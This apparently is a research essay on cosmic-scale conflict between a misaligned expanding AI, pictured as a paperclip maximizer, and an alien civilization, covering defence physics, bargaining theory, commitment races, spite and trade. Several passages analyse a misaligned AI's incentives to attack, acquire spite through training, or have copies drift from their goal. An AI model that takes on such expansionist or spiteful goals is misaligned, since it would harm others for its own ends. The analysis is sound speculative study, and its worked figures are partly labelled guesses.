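A civilization that cares mostly about energy could lose even more. Matter falling into a fast-spinning black hole can release around 40% of its mass as energy, while hydrogen fusion releases 0.7%. If fear of beams kept such a civilization away from its black holes and left it with fusion, it would get less than a fiftieth of the energy it could have had, and *R* could fall below 0.02 even if no one attacked. The defender can avoid this worst case by treating its power plants at black holes as expendable, sending the energy out to mobile habitats and rebuilding whatever it loses. It can also save its matter for later. A comment on Stone's essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term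 future* (2025) notes that in 100 to 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will cut the Local Group, the small cluster that contains the Milky Way and Andromeda, off from everything outside it. The same will happen to other clusters, so most of the border will need defending only until then. A civilization that plans to do most of its computing in the cold far future could wait that long and lose very little.

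Distance also limits the burden of defence. Over hundreds of millions of light-years, attacks are harder to aim and defenders get more warning, so galaxies deep inside the territory probably need less protection. Suppose a civilization fills a ball 500 million light-years in radius, with neighbours on every side, and defence uses up a tenth of the value of every galaxy within 50 million light-years of the border. That belt contains 27% of its galaxies, so *d* is slightly under 0.03 and *R* is about 0.97. The tenth and the width of the belt are guesses. On this view, the other civilization keeps nearly everything unless its goals require the things that are hardest to defend.

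### Why a paperclip maximizer might stay at home

The standard example of a misaligned AI is one whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, with no interest in peace for its own sake. Millidge argues that once no empty galaxies are left to claim, even this AI would leave its neighbours alone, because an invasion would use more energy than it gained and the AI would end up with fewer paperclips.

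Millidge does not calculate whether an attack would be worth the energy it used, and a rough estimate gives less support for a stable border than the essay suggests. Suppose each projectile in the largest salvo Millidge mentions, a quintillion (10¹⁸) of them, weighs a tonne. Together they would have about the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, and launching them at 0.9 of light speed would take about 10³⁸ joules, which a 10³⁵-watt supply provides in twenty minutes. Running that supply for a million years would use 3 × 10⁴⁸ joules. The stars of a large galaxy will give off about a million times more over the next ten billion years. A million-year bombardment would therefore be worth trying even if it had only one chance in a hundred thousand of winning the galaxy intact.

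The conclusion still holds because the defender can respond. Suppose that for every unit of resources the defender puts into the war, the attacker must put in *k* units to prevail. A defender about to lose a galaxy of value *V* has reason to spend nearly all of *V* to keep it, and a war this slow gives it time to raise its effort. An attacker that expects this must be ready to spend *kV* to win whatever is left of *V*. If *k* is greater than 1, the attacker ends up with fewer paperclips than if it had not fought. For deflecting projectiles alone, *k* appears to be closer to 50,000, though it could be far lower for a whole war.

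This game-theoretic argument holds only if the defender would fight to the end and the attacker knows it. The probes at the frontier have to carry their policy with them, which may help, since a fixed policy is harder to bluff with than a flexible one. The argument also assumes that the attacker minds losing resources. No value of *k* deters an attacker that will give up resources to see the other side suffer, and such attackers are part of the case for war.

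If the reasoning is right, the border would be very durable. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* likewise argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could hold them indefinitely, and any later trades or gifts would start from that first allocation.

### Shorter distances

Millidge accepts that defence loses much of its advantage at smaller scales. Between neighbouring stars, or within a galaxy that two factions share, the attacker's information is years or centuries old rather than millions of years old, and projectiles arrive with less warning and against a noisier background. Millidge thinks defenders who use the same methods would still have a slight advantage.

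A habitat can weaken a beam attack by changing speed just after the attacker's last look, because the attacker must then widen the beam to cover every place the habitat could have reached to be sure of hitting it. The last column of the table gives the change of speed needed to make the widened beam no stronger than sunlight on Earth. The figures ignore gravity and assume that the attacker aims the whole beam at one habitat.

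| Attacker's position | Age of its information | Power of the beam | Speed change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring star, 5 light-years | 10 years | one Sun (4 × 10²⁶ watts) | 900 metres per second |
| Same galaxy, 50,000 light-years | 100,000 years | 10³⁵ watts | 1,500 metres per second |
| Andromeda's distance, 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 10³⁵ watts | 30 metres per second |
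| 10 million light-years | 20 million years | 10³⁵ watts | 8 metres per second |

A habitat can occasionally change its velocity by a kilometre per second to dodge an attack, but doing so every few years will use up its fuel. In the worst case, an enemy holds most of the same galaxy and can aim the output of all its stars at a target a few light-years away, and no realistic amount of dodging would help.

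Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies implies a typical spacing of about 10 million light-years, four times the distance to Andromeda, so most galaxies along the border are safer than the ones in Millidge's model. The exceptions are galaxies that both sides reach before either has finished settling them. Suppose two equal civilizations expand at half the speed of light and need 4 million years to fill a galaxy, the shortest of the estimates mentioned earlier. On a border a billion light-years across, the contested strip is about 2 million light-years thick and contains some 1,700 galaxies, while a ball a billion light-years across on either side holds more than half a million. Millidge expects a short war over each contested galaxy, after which the winner keeps all of it.

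The number of galaxies in the strip depends heavily on how fast settlers fill each one. At the slowest estimate, 300 million years, the strip would contain over 100,000 galaxies, and the border would be a broad war zone. The low figure seems more likely for probes that can travel between galaxies at half the speed of light, since they could cross a galaxy in only about 200,000 years.

In an interview with Wiblin, Sandberg doubts that safety increases steadily with distance. Attack is easy in Earth orbit because everything is close together. Mars is much harder to hit because a target there has months to move. But as a civilization gets better at travelling between stars, each solar system becomes easy to reach again, and he thinks several hostile parties would find it hard to share one. At the scale of a galaxy, conflict may again take too long to organize, though he calls this very unclear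 and says it depends partly on physics. He is most confident about the largest scale, where cosmic expansion carries regions apart until even a declaration of war cannot arrive. His view is consistent with Millidge's about the border between two civilizations but allows for more conflict within each.

### A much larger attacker

The anonymous critic calls Millidge's reasoning circular because it starts from two equal sides, which is unlikely. An earlier start can easily leave one civilization with several times the territory of the other. But equality matters less to the argument than the critic supposes. An attacker with a thousand galaxies still has to use *k* units of resources for each unit the defender uses, so attacking is still a bad use of resources even if the attacker has plenty of them.

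A wealthy attacker could lower *k*, though, by firing more projectiles than the defences can handle. An attacker that puts 10³⁵ watts into one-tonne projectiles can send nearly 9,000 a second at every star in a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Millidge thinks one defensive laser system could handle hundreds or thousands a second, so about ten systems per star would be enough. A thousand galaxies firing together could send nearly 9 million a second per star, or overwhelm one region of the galaxy by aiming everything at it.

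Geography helps the defender somewhat. The attacker's nearest thousand galaxies would be spread over some 75 million light-years on its side of the border. Shots from the far end would arrive with millions of years of warning, and the galaxies behind the target could send help in the meantime. But if the attacker can use more than *kV* in the attack, the defender loses even if it uses everything it has, so it may prefer to give in. A stable border is therefore a poor prediction for a civilization with only a handful of galaxies. Millidge's model assumes that neither side has better technology, and the prediction would be even worse if the attacker did.

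### Replicators inside the galaxy

*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*, by contrast, identifies self-copying probes as the only weapon that can destroy a whole galaxy from outside, because they use the target's own matter and energy. If each probe makes ten copies every 5,000 years, a million arrivals become 10¹⁷ in 55,000 years, and clearing the galaxy takes another 2 to 10 million years. The defender has to watch the entire halo around its galaxy, about 10¹⁶ cubic light-years. According to the paper, it must also stop every probe, because one survivor can restart the process.

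That last requirement is too strong. If each probe makes ten copies, a defender can stop an outbreak by destroying more than nine tenths of every generation before it reproduces. Each probe then leaves fewer than one successor on average, so the outbreak dies out even though some probes always get past the first line of defense. The growth rate is also for an empty galaxy, where raw material is unclaimed. In a settled galaxy, most of the good sites have owners, and a new factory can be detected by its heat.

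The attacker's probes also accumulate errors. Without error correction, radiation would flip every bit in a probe's memory several times during a 25-million-year crossing. If one copy in a thousand goes wrong, only 37% of probes are still exact copies after a thousand generations. Some mutants will lose the instruction to attack but keep the instruction to copy, and these should outbreed the rest. A mature civilization could probably solve most of this with error correction and faster ships, so these errors are weak protection for the defender.

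Millidge treats infiltration as a serious long-term strategy for the attacker. After a long bombardment, probes slip through gaps in the sensor network and use wreckage to build beam weapons only hundreds or thousands of light-years from their targets. The defender then has all the disadvantages of short range. The strategy's success depends on whether the network inside the galaxy keeps working under fire. Millidge says the defender must make sure that it does, but doesn't show how. Among the objections that need no new physics, this one seems the most serious for a border between equals.

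### New physics, and attacks by message

Faster-than-light travel or wormholes would invalidate the whole analysis, as Millidge says. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone lists several dangers that might end a galactic civilization, including vacuum decay, a possibility at the edge of known physics. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If it isn't, a sufficiently violent event could start a bubble of the lower state that spreads at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Stone doubts that anyone could defend themselves if aliens set one off.

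One reply to Stone holds that a civilization with even a single Dyson swarm is nearly invulnerable unless current physics is deeply wrong. That is probably too confident, because physicists have not ruled out vacuum decay. A vacuum decay bubble would be useless for conquest, since it would destroy the territory the attacker wanted and then the attacker's own, so a paperclip maximizer has every reason not to create one. The danger comes from someone who wants less of everything, or who wants to make a threat. Even then, cosmic expansion would keep the bubble from reaching the most distant regions.

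Attack by information needs no new physics, and Millidge sets it aside in a footnote. A hostile program or a corrupting idea travels at the speed of light, takes almost no resources to send and does not have to brake. Millidge guesses that computer security completely favours the defender in the long run, since breaking good encryption is far harder than using it. But a civilization can also be harmed by a message it chooses to read and believe, which encryption does not prevent. Millidge simply assumes that a civilization would be unified enough, and have good enough error correction, to stop harmful ideas from taking hold.

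Neither side of a real frontier would be sure of that. Each consists of copies that have been out of contact with one another for millions of years, and an attacker needs to persuade only some of them. A civilization can refuse to run any program or study any design that comes from across the border, which takes little effort and probably works. Refusing to listen at all is safer still, but it leaves the civilization no way to learn that the other side would accept a deal.

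## The view that contact ends in war

Two sides that would both accept a deal can still end up fighting, which is odd because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. If the AI and the other civilization could foresee how a war would end, they could agree to that result without fighting and keep what the war would have destroyed. Anyone who expects contact to end in war has to explain why the two sides wouldn't reach such an agreement.

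### The bargaining range

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, reduced the puzzle to a simple model. Two sides, A and B, dispute some territory, and each values the whole of it at 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*. The war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. On average, A gets *p* − *a* from fighting and B gets 1 − *p* − *b*. A peaceful division that gives A a share *x* leaves both sides better off whenever

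*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

The divisions that satisfy this condition make up the *bargaining range*. Suppose A is the AI, the two sides are evenly matched, and war would reduce each side's expected payoff by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3. Both then prefer any division that gives the AI between 0.3 and 0.7 to war. The width of the range is *a* + *b*, so the more destructive a war would be, the more divisions both sides prefer to it. This part of the case for peace comes from game theory and holds even where attack is as easy as defence.

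Fearon assumes that the sides can divide the territory as finely as they like. That is reasonable for a border region with thousands of galaxies, but one side might care about something that can't be divided, such as the only giant black hole for millions of light-years. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the sides could still draw lots for it. If the lottery gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would, each expects 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it would expect from fighting. The loser could still fight after the draw, so an indivisible prize is dangerous only if the sides can't trust each other to keep a deal.

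### Secrets and old news

The range disappears if both sides are too confident. If each is certain of victory, each expects 0.8 from war, and no division gives both of them 0.8. In general, the range disappears when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 + *a* + *b*, which in the example means an average of more than 70%.

Fearon argues that two rational sides with the same evidence should agree on the odds. If they disagree this much, at least one side must know something the other doesn't and have a reason to hide it. Such reasons are common. Because a weak side gains by claiming to be strong, nobody believes such claims without proof, and a strong side may lose its advantage by providing that proof. In 1904, Japan could not show Russia why it expected to do well in a war without revealing how it planned to fight.

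Distance makes the problem worse, since each side sees the other's arsenal as it was millions of years ago. It also weakens Powell's objection that secrets do more to explain why wars start than why they last. On Earth, each side usually knows what the other can do after a few years of fighting. Between galaxies 10 million light-years apart, an attacker waits at least 20 million years to learn what its first salvo did, so learning from a dozen salvos in turn would take at least 240 million years.

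Very capable agents might have better ways to learn about each other. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton considers which causes of war would remain between artificial general intelligences. Such agents might, for example, let each other inspect copies of themselves. Clifton gives three reasons this could fail. Two concern the early years of AI, when a system might be able to start a war before it can build a trustworthy successor, or might fall behind if it stopped to build one. An AI that has been expanding for a hundred million years has had time to overcome both problems.

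The remaining reason does apply at a frontier. A huge civilization's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that a neighbour could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation, and might never be sure it had the real details. This is a guess, though a plausible one for a civilization whose regions have been out of touch for ages. Still, mistakes about the odds matter less when war uses up more resources. If attacking a settled galaxy would use up far more than the AI could gain by taking it, the AI can badly overestimate its chances and still see that it shouldn't attack.

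### Promises that expire

A *commitment problem* arises when a deal fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. Suppose the AI's probes have just landed in a galaxy where the other civilization already has some industry. The probes are weak now, but in ten thousand years they may be as strong as their neighbours. The AI could offer to stay in a small corner of the galaxy forever, but once its probes were strong, it would do better to demand half. The other civilization knows this, so it may attack while it still has the advantage. Fearon observes that the declining side in such a case fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack.

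Powell works out how big the change in strength must be. Let war destroy a fraction *q* of the stake, and let one side's chance of winning be about to rise by Δ. If both sides are patient, no promise can prevent a war when

Δ(1 − *q*) > *q*

A rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough if war destroys 10% of the stake, but the rise must be more than 67 points if war destroys 40%.

The rise must also be fast, because when strength shifts slowly, the sides can adjust their terms as they go. Sides based in galaxies 10 million light-years apart need 20 million years to exchange an offer and a reply, so a shift that would look gradual to neighbours on one planet could be complete before the reply arrived. Forces stationed close together on the frontier can bargain much faster, but they may not control what their own side does in the galaxies behind them.

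Large shifts in power should be rare between mature civilizations. Robin Hanson guesses that expanding civilizations come close to the limits of technology within a few million years, after which neither side can expect a breakthrough. New landings in contested galaxies are the clearest exception, so this mechanism supports Millidge's expectation of short wars there more than it supports the expectation of a general war.

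A side that gains a lot by striking first creates a similar problem, since each day of talks gives the other side a chance to strike. Let the AI win with probability *p*₁ if it attacks and *p*₂ if it waits and has to defend. The deals that neither side would break by attacking are those with

*p*₁ − *a* < *x* < *p*₂ + *b*

Suppose war would leave each side worse off by 0.2 of the total they are dividing. No peaceful division is then acceptable to both if the AI's chance of winning is more than 40 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is attacked first. If defenders have the advantage, the range of acceptable divisions grows. An AI that wins 30% of the time when it attacks and 70% when it defends would accept any share above 0.1, and the other civilization would let it have up to 0.9. A beam weapon can strike without warning, which favors attacking first, but it does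 little against a population that has already scattered.

Powell also considers a case in which neither side's strength changes. Deterring an enemy forever is expensive, and at some point it may be cheaper to eliminate the enemy. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of keeping ahead of the Soviet Union might eventually drive the United States to war. In Powell's model, at least one side prefers war if the fighting would destroy less than the two sides together spend on arms. If each civilization spends 3% of its resources on defence, war is worthwhile only if it eliminates one of them while destroying less than 3% of their combined resources. That seems very unlikely for civilizations with a million galaxies each. A smaller victory would save the winner little, because it would still have to guard the new border.

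A war can also benefit part of one side while hurting that side as a whole. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction starts a war because winning would help it stay in power, and its rivals cannot credibly promise to compensate it for keeping the peace. Copies of the AI near the frontier might have a similar motive if they had drifted from the original goal and received more resources in wartime. An AI whose copies all share one goal would not have this problem, but no one knows whether they would keep sharing it for hundreds of millions of years.

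### Attacks out of fear

People have seriously argued for striking a growing rival early. Korhonen describes how, in 1954, a study group working for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed provoking a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten America. The group reasoned that if war has some chance of breaking out every year, it will come eventually, and a later war will be worse.

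Korhonen replies that such an attack must leave no one able to strike back. If 5,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would number 7 billion again in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen says 700, which would require growth of about 2%.) Either period is far shorter than the millions of years that an attack between galaxies takes. The attacker also has to worry about bait, because a cautious civilization could make one of its regions look backward to find out which neighbours attack the weak.

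These points give good reason to doubt that fear alone would cause a war, but they apply less well to an AI that wants territory. Korhonen assumes that a civilization with no reason to fear retaliation has no reason to attack either, and he sets aside attacks driven by ideology. Even a misaligned AI that was already safe could want the other civilization's matter. It might also accept losing a tenth of its galaxies, where a human government would be horrified at losing ten cities. Korhonen himself warns against generalizing from one species.

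### Demands fixed in advance

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels, they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that AIs could face the same problem. An agent that cares only about consequences gives in to a threat once it is sure the threat is real. Each side therefore gains by fixing its demands before it learns what the other demands, and if both do this, their demands may clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each program themselves to punish bullies. Because their definitions of bullying differ slightly, they are locked into all-out war when they meet many years later.

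This applies well to a cosmic frontier, because the probes have to carry their policy with them. Suppose the AI's probes insist on 60% of a contested region and the other civilization's insist on 50%. Any share between 30% and 70% for the AI would have been better for both than fighting, but the fixed demands add up to 110%. According to Clifton, being good at making and proving commitments doesn't remove the danger, since an agent must sometimes commit before it knows what others have committed to. Of the causes of war that don't require strange preferences, this one seems the most likely to remain between very capable agents.

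How bad it would be depends on what happens when demands overlap. Clifton lists an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's for bargainers who disagree about what is fair. If the other side demands 6 units out of 10 and you think 5 is fair, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more, and the two sides still usually reach a deal. By the same rule, a side that considers 50% fair would refuse a demand for 55% about one time in eleven.

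*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes graduated punishment instead. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it was willing to leave, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%. The loss is three times the overlap, but far from total. If both demand 60%, however, each ends up with only 20%, and if both demand two thirds, each ends up with nothing. Losses stay small only if the two ideas of fairness are close to begin with. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* reports no convincing argument that most superintelligences would agree on what is fair.

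According to the 2025 essay, neither side has to rush, either. Each side needs to fix its demands before it learns the other's, but it can think for as long as it likes before then, and an expanding AI might have hundreds of millions of years. The author later found a possible flaw. An agent might do better by making an exception and yielding to any opponent that fixed a greedy demand without knowing about the exception. If many agents did that, agents would benefit from greedy demands after all and would start racing to fix them again.

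Probes have an advantage over drivers in a game of Chicken because their policy can contain conditions, such as "hold what we reached first and demand nothing beyond it". Two civilizations could arrive at that rule separately because it doesn't require them to agree on the value of a galaxy. It is a guess that they would, and a misaligned AI trained to win negotiations might choose a more aggressive policy. If defence has the advantage, punishment across a border also takes a lot of resources, which makes extreme threats harder to carry out and therefore less useful.

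### Spite

So far, both sides have seen the damage as a cost. A side with *spiteful preferences* wants others to fail at what they care about, even at some cost to itself. Suppose the AI counts each unit that the other civilization loses as a gain of *s* units for itself. In Fearon's model, the bargaining range then shrinks from *a* + *b* to

(*a* + *b*)/(1 + *s*)

With *s* = 1 and costs of 0.2 each, the AI refuses anything below 0.5, and the other civilization prefers peace as long as the AI takes no more than 0.7. Spite on one side therefore worsens the terms, but the range of possible deals closes completely only if the AI cares about nothing except the other side's losses. If both sides are spiteful, the range closes much sooner, once their values of *s* multiply to 1, for instance when each side cares as much about the other's losses as about its own gains.

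Clifton likewise thinks it quite unlikely that an agent would lose literally nothing from war by its own standards. He is more concerned about milder spite, which narrows the range of settlements both sides prefer to war, so that smaller mistakes about strength or smaller clashes between demands could start one. He also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish the other side forever than accept anything less than their preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences behave like agents with clashing commitments, although neither chose to commit.

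A strong defence also deters attacks motivated by mild spite. An attacker that loses *k* units for each unit of damage it inflicts will fight out of spite alone only if *s* is greater than *k*.

Spite can arise through selection. When success is relative, an agent can get ahead by hurting its rivals as well as by doing better itself, and Clifton notes that some kinds of AI training might reward this. Hurting a rival helps most when there are only two competitors. An AI with a dozen neighbours that weakens itself to ruin one of them helps the other eleven more than itself, so selection for spite should be weaker in a crowded universe. A desire to harm others that an AI acquired before it left Earth could still persist, since its probes may copy their goals accurately for a very long time.

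### Hanson's nightmare

Robin Hanson's 2022 post "An Alien War Nightmare", reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, gives the most detailed picture of a war between expanding civilizations. Hanson agrees that long-range beams are of little use against targets that keep moving unpredictably. The side with more military resources nearby would win battles, so the outcome would depend on how fast each side could move resources to the border.

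If a civilization's parts cooperate no better with each other than with strangers, the border has no special importance, and each part has to watch all its neighbours. If they do cooperate better, they will expect trouble at the border and send resources there. Launching a tiny seed at half the speed of light is feasible because the seed can grow at its destination. An army can't grow this way in territory someone else holds, and Hanson thinks that moving large amounts of matter at more than about 2% of light speed may take a prohibitive amount of energy, unless the receivers can recover that energy when the matter arrives.

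If one side taxes its interior more heavily or moves its resources faster, it will eventually have far more resources at the border than its neighbour. If defence isn't too much easier than attack, the weaker side can see that it will lose, so it flees or surrenders. The stronger side then advances and repeats this. Hanson suggests that, advancing at 2% of light speed, it might take the neighbour's whole territory within the roughly hundred billion years before cosmic expansion separates galaxy clusters for good.

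That last step works only for a small neighbour. Light can still cover 16.5 billion comoving light-years, so a front moving at 2% of light speed can cover only 330 million, or about 310 million if the war starts a billion years from now. In a spherical territory a billion light-years across, a flat front that advances 310 million light-years from one side takes less than a quarter of the volume. If stronger neighbours closed in from every direction, they would take about 95%.

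The result depends heavily on the 2%, which is a guess. Matter moving at 2% of light speed carries kinetic energy equal to 0.02% of its mass, a small part of the 0.7% that hydrogen fusion releases. At 10% of light speed, it carries 0.5%. A civilization with near-perfect engines could supply that energy by fusing about 0.7 kilograms of hydrogen for every kilogram it moved, not counting fuel for braking. At that speed, it could cross most of the territories in the model by Hanson and colleagues.

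An attacker needs resources as well as speed. If a civilization 500 million light-years in radius moved everything it had into its outermost 50 million light-years, which hold 27% of its galaxies, its forces there would be less than four times as strong as before. To outnumber a defender ten to one, it would have to concentrate its forces on one stretch of the border and leave others weak. At 2% of light speed, matter from the centre would take more than 20 billion years to arrive. If attackers need a large advantage to win, the defender has plenty of time to respond.

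The nightmare can do great damage even if no one attacks. Civilizations have to decide how much to prepare long before they know anything about their neighbours, and fear may push them to build strong governments that send much of what they have to the border. When two such civilizations meet, they may simply have wasted it all. Hanson thinks the waste could reach the vast majority of available resources if five conditions hold together:

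- Civilizations care about the very long term.
- They can move military resources quickly and cheaply, but cannot easily turn them back to civilian use.
- Defence has only a modest advantage.
- Governments are strong enough to tax the interior for the border.
- They are too weak to stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering.

The last two conditions are hard to meet together. A government that can tax millions of galaxies for billions of years can probably also order its border forces to fight to the end. It would have good reason to, since an attacker can't win easily against a defender that never surrenders. A patient civilization can also use whatever stockpiled matter it has left once cosmic expansion has carried the enemy out of reach. But a society that puts half its resources into weapons it never fires has a retained value of at most 0.5, unless it can recover some of those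 resources later.

Hanson adds that where three civilizations meet, two can ally against the third and partly surround it as they advance. Each civilization therefore has reason to seem similar to its neighbours so that they choose it as an ally. An AI with an unusual goal could be the one the others ally against, and so could the civilization it meets, if that civilization's remaining neighbours are AIs that resemble each other.

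### Does expansion itself breed war?

Two writers have argued that spreading through space makes war more likely, whoever does the spreading. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would diverge into species with different bodies, minds and ideologies, and would live too far apart for any government to keep the peace. Each species would have reason to suspect the others and to strike first. The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a related argument about the solar system in *Dark Skies* (2020). He expects colonies to become rivals of Earth and thinks the ability to redirect asteroids would give them terrible weapons. He advises humanity not to build such colonies.

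Fearon's paper answers the first half of this argument well. The lack of a government explains why nothing stops two sides from fighting, but not why they would prefer a war to a division that left both better off. To explain that preference, Torres needs one of the failures above, most likely a large advantage in striking first. Deudney's colonies might well have that advantage, since rocks and rockets can cross a solar system in months or years, but galaxies with scattered populations probably wouldn't.

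Their concern therefore applies more to the inside of an expanding civilization than to its border with another civilization. But if the AI's copies split into hostile factions, the other civilization might border several armed powers, and a treaty with one of them would not bind the rest.

### Weapons that could ruin whole regions

Stone's worry about vacuum decay, a bubble of altered space that destroys everything it reaches, is an example of a broader argument that some call the vulnerable universe hypothesis. If any one of many independent powers can ruin an entire region, sooner or later one of them will, by accident or on purpose. Ord has made a similar point about risks that nobody can defend against. In one century, a civilization with 100 billion settled star systems faces as much of this risk as a single system would in 100 billion centuries.

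Suppose a region has a million galaxies, each under separate control, and a single use of the weapon would destroy them all. For the region to have an even chance of lasting 10 billion years, each galaxy's chance of using the weapon must stay below about 7 in 10¹⁷ per year.

That calculation treats the galaxies as independent. Copies of one AI that follow one plan might all refrain for the same reason, in which case a million galaxies would be hardly more dangerous than one. Different civilizations might also agree to refrain, since nearly any goal is easier to achieve in a region that hasn't been destroyed. The weapon may also be impossible. Little is known about this, and Stone's own estimate of the probability that dangers of this kind are real and could destroy a galactic civilization varies between 20% and 70% from day to day.

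A weapon like this makes war so destructive for both sides that almost any division is better, so the bargaining range covers nearly the whole territory. A civilization with ten galaxies could deter an AI with a million. But a wider range lets each side gain more by committing early to a large share, which makes commitment races more tempting and more dangerous. A threat to destroy everything, including oneself, is also hard to believe unless a machine will carry it out automatically, and such a machine can go off by mistake.

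Self-copying probes built only to destroy would ruin a region more slowly, but they require no new physics. In a 2015 post in the same collection, Hanson argues that a universe full of such "griefers" would be unstable. A griefer that controls a large enough volume does better by switching to rapid growth, and once one succeeds, the others have little chance of stopping it. If Hanson is right, the destroyers turn into ordinary expanding civilizations, but they could destroy others before that happens.

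### What the other civilization keeps

The losses depend less on who wins than on how long the war lasts and how far the damage spreads. The figures in the table are invented. They assume that the other civilization fills a ball 500 million light-years in radius, has enemies on every side, and values every galaxy equally. They exclude the resources used for defence in peacetime. The attrition rows also assume that the civilization saves its resources for use after the war, and that the fighting uses up 2% of what remains every billion years.

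| How the war goes | Retained value |
|---|---|
| Attrition for 10 billion years | 0.82 |
| Attrition for 100 billion years | 0.13 |
| Ruined border zone 10 million light-years deep | 0.94 |
| Ruined border zone 50 million light-years deep | 0.73 |
| Ruined border zone 100 million light-years deep | 0.51 |
| Mutual ruin | close to 0 |

A war of attrition can therefore be worse than a much more violent one that ends quickly. A war that uses up two percent per billion years is very slow, but it uses up nearly everything if it lasts until cosmic expansion separates the two sides. A ruined zone may even end the fighting, because an attacker would have to cross tens of millions of light-years without usable resources. A defender might ruin its own border galaxies for that reason, as retreating armies have burned crops.

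With diminishing returns, the middle rows look much better. Mutual ruin does not, because it leaves nothing to continue with. The other civilization then keeps only what it had already achieved by using its galaxies, which is almost nothing if it had been saving them for the cold far future.

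## The view that the two sides divide, trade or merge their goals

An agreement could save what a war would destroy and free much of what each side uses to guard against war. Under a border treaty, which needs the least trust, the sides settle who owns what and cut the forces that face each other. Under a trade, each side keeps its territory but changes how it uses some of that territory to suit the other. In a merger, which needs the most trust, both sides hand their territory to a successor that pursues one combined goal.

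### A treaty in place of an arms race

A border can be stable without a treaty, but a treaty would let both sides use fewer resources for defence. If a civilization uses 3% of its resources for defence and a treaty lets it manage with 1%, its retained value rises from 0.97 to 0.99. The gain cannot exceed the share of resources that defence was using, so a treaty adds little for a civilization whose defences use few resources. It would add far more for the civilizations in Hanson's nightmare, which put most of their resources into weapons, provided they agreed to it before building the weapons.

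Both sides still need some defence after a treaty. A civilization that gathered its scattered habitats together because of the treaty could lose everything if it failed, and it may have other neighbours who agreed to nothing. The stockpiles and launchers near the border are most of what the two sides can safely give up. They can also exchange claims in the strip where both landed before either had finished settling, until neither has an outpost deep among the other's galaxies, where attackers do best.

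In *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Sandberg listed conditions that would stop a war in space, including a flat border between sides with nearly equal technology, an advantage for defenders, and scorched-earth strategies, in which a losing side ruins its territory before the enemy can use it. He left out mutually assured destruction because he thinks it stops working on a large enough scale. None of these conditions depends on trust, and a treaty is easiest to make when both sides would have reason to keep it anyway.

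### What two civilizations could offer each other

Sandberg doubts that civilizations would trade raw materials, because shipping would use up the wealth the trade created. Accelerating a tonne to half the speed of light takes energy equivalent to 15% of its mass, about what fusing 22 tonnes of hydrogen releases, and the cargo then has to brake. Slower shipping takes less energy, but most large galaxies contain much the same elements, so there is hardly anything worth sending. Sandberg expects trade in information or services instead. Signals can cross other civilizations' territory, so a civilization could trade with partners far beyond its nearest neighbour.

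If both sides have reached the limits of technology, neither needs the other's engine designs. Each still has information the other could not work out for itself, such as the history of life on its home planet, and may also have the results of long computations. Computers across a galaxy might work for a million years on a mathematical question whose answer fits into a short message, so two civilizations that want the same answers can divide the work. The recipient of a message risks receiving a hostile program or idea. A formal proof is safer than a program because the recipient can check it line by line with its own tools.

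At these distances, a service means doing something on one's own territory that the other side values. Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't mind what is written on them. The other civilization wants its ancestors' songs recorded in as many places as possible and doesn't mind what they are written on. The AI could engrave a song on every paperclip, and the other civilization could bend its recording wire into paperclips. Each would give up little to do something that matters a great deal to the other. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives a one-sided version, in which a staple maker finds a design that leaves room for a paperclip inside each staple. It will add the paperclip only if the paperclip maker leaves it a larger share of the resources.

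Trade can therefore require little sacrifice when two civilizations have very different goals. If they care about different features of an object, the same object can satisfy both. Two AIs that each want the same atoms for their own kind of paperclip, however, compete for every atom.

Suppose the two territories are equal in size. The engraving takes 1% of the AI's output and is worth as much to the other civilization as 10% of its own output. The same holds in reverse. Each side gives up 0.01 and gains 0.10, so it ends up with 1.09 times what it would have had alone. If the other civilization also uses 2% of its output for defence, it ends up with 1.07 times.

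There is a general test for two sides with linear returns. Take any object they could make from a tonne of matter. Let α be its value to the AI, as a fraction of the most the AI could get from that tonne, and let β be the same fraction for the other civilization. Both sides can gain from trade if some object has

α + β > 1

The engraved paperclip scores 0.99 + 0.10, or 1.09. If no design scores above 1, the goals only compete. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that mutually beneficial trade is much less likely between groups with linear preferences. This may be because the best design for one purpose can leave no room for another, so no combined design scores above 1. For example, an AI that wants the smallest paperclips that still count as paperclips may have nowhere to engrave a song. The 10% in the example is invented, and nobody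 knows what a typical figure would be.

Two sides whose goals need different resources could do much better. Tomasik imagines a paperclip maker that wants planets rich in iron and carbon, and a civilization that wants stars to power simulated minds. With advanced technology, the two might cooperate by fusing hydrogen all the way to iron, which releases about 0.9% of the hydrogen's mass as energy. The civilization could use the energy and the paperclip maker the iron, so each would get nearly everything it wanted from both territories. If the territories were equal in size, the civilization's retained value would approach 2. The arrangement fails if the civilization would rather drop matter into black holes, which yields far more energy and leaves no iron.

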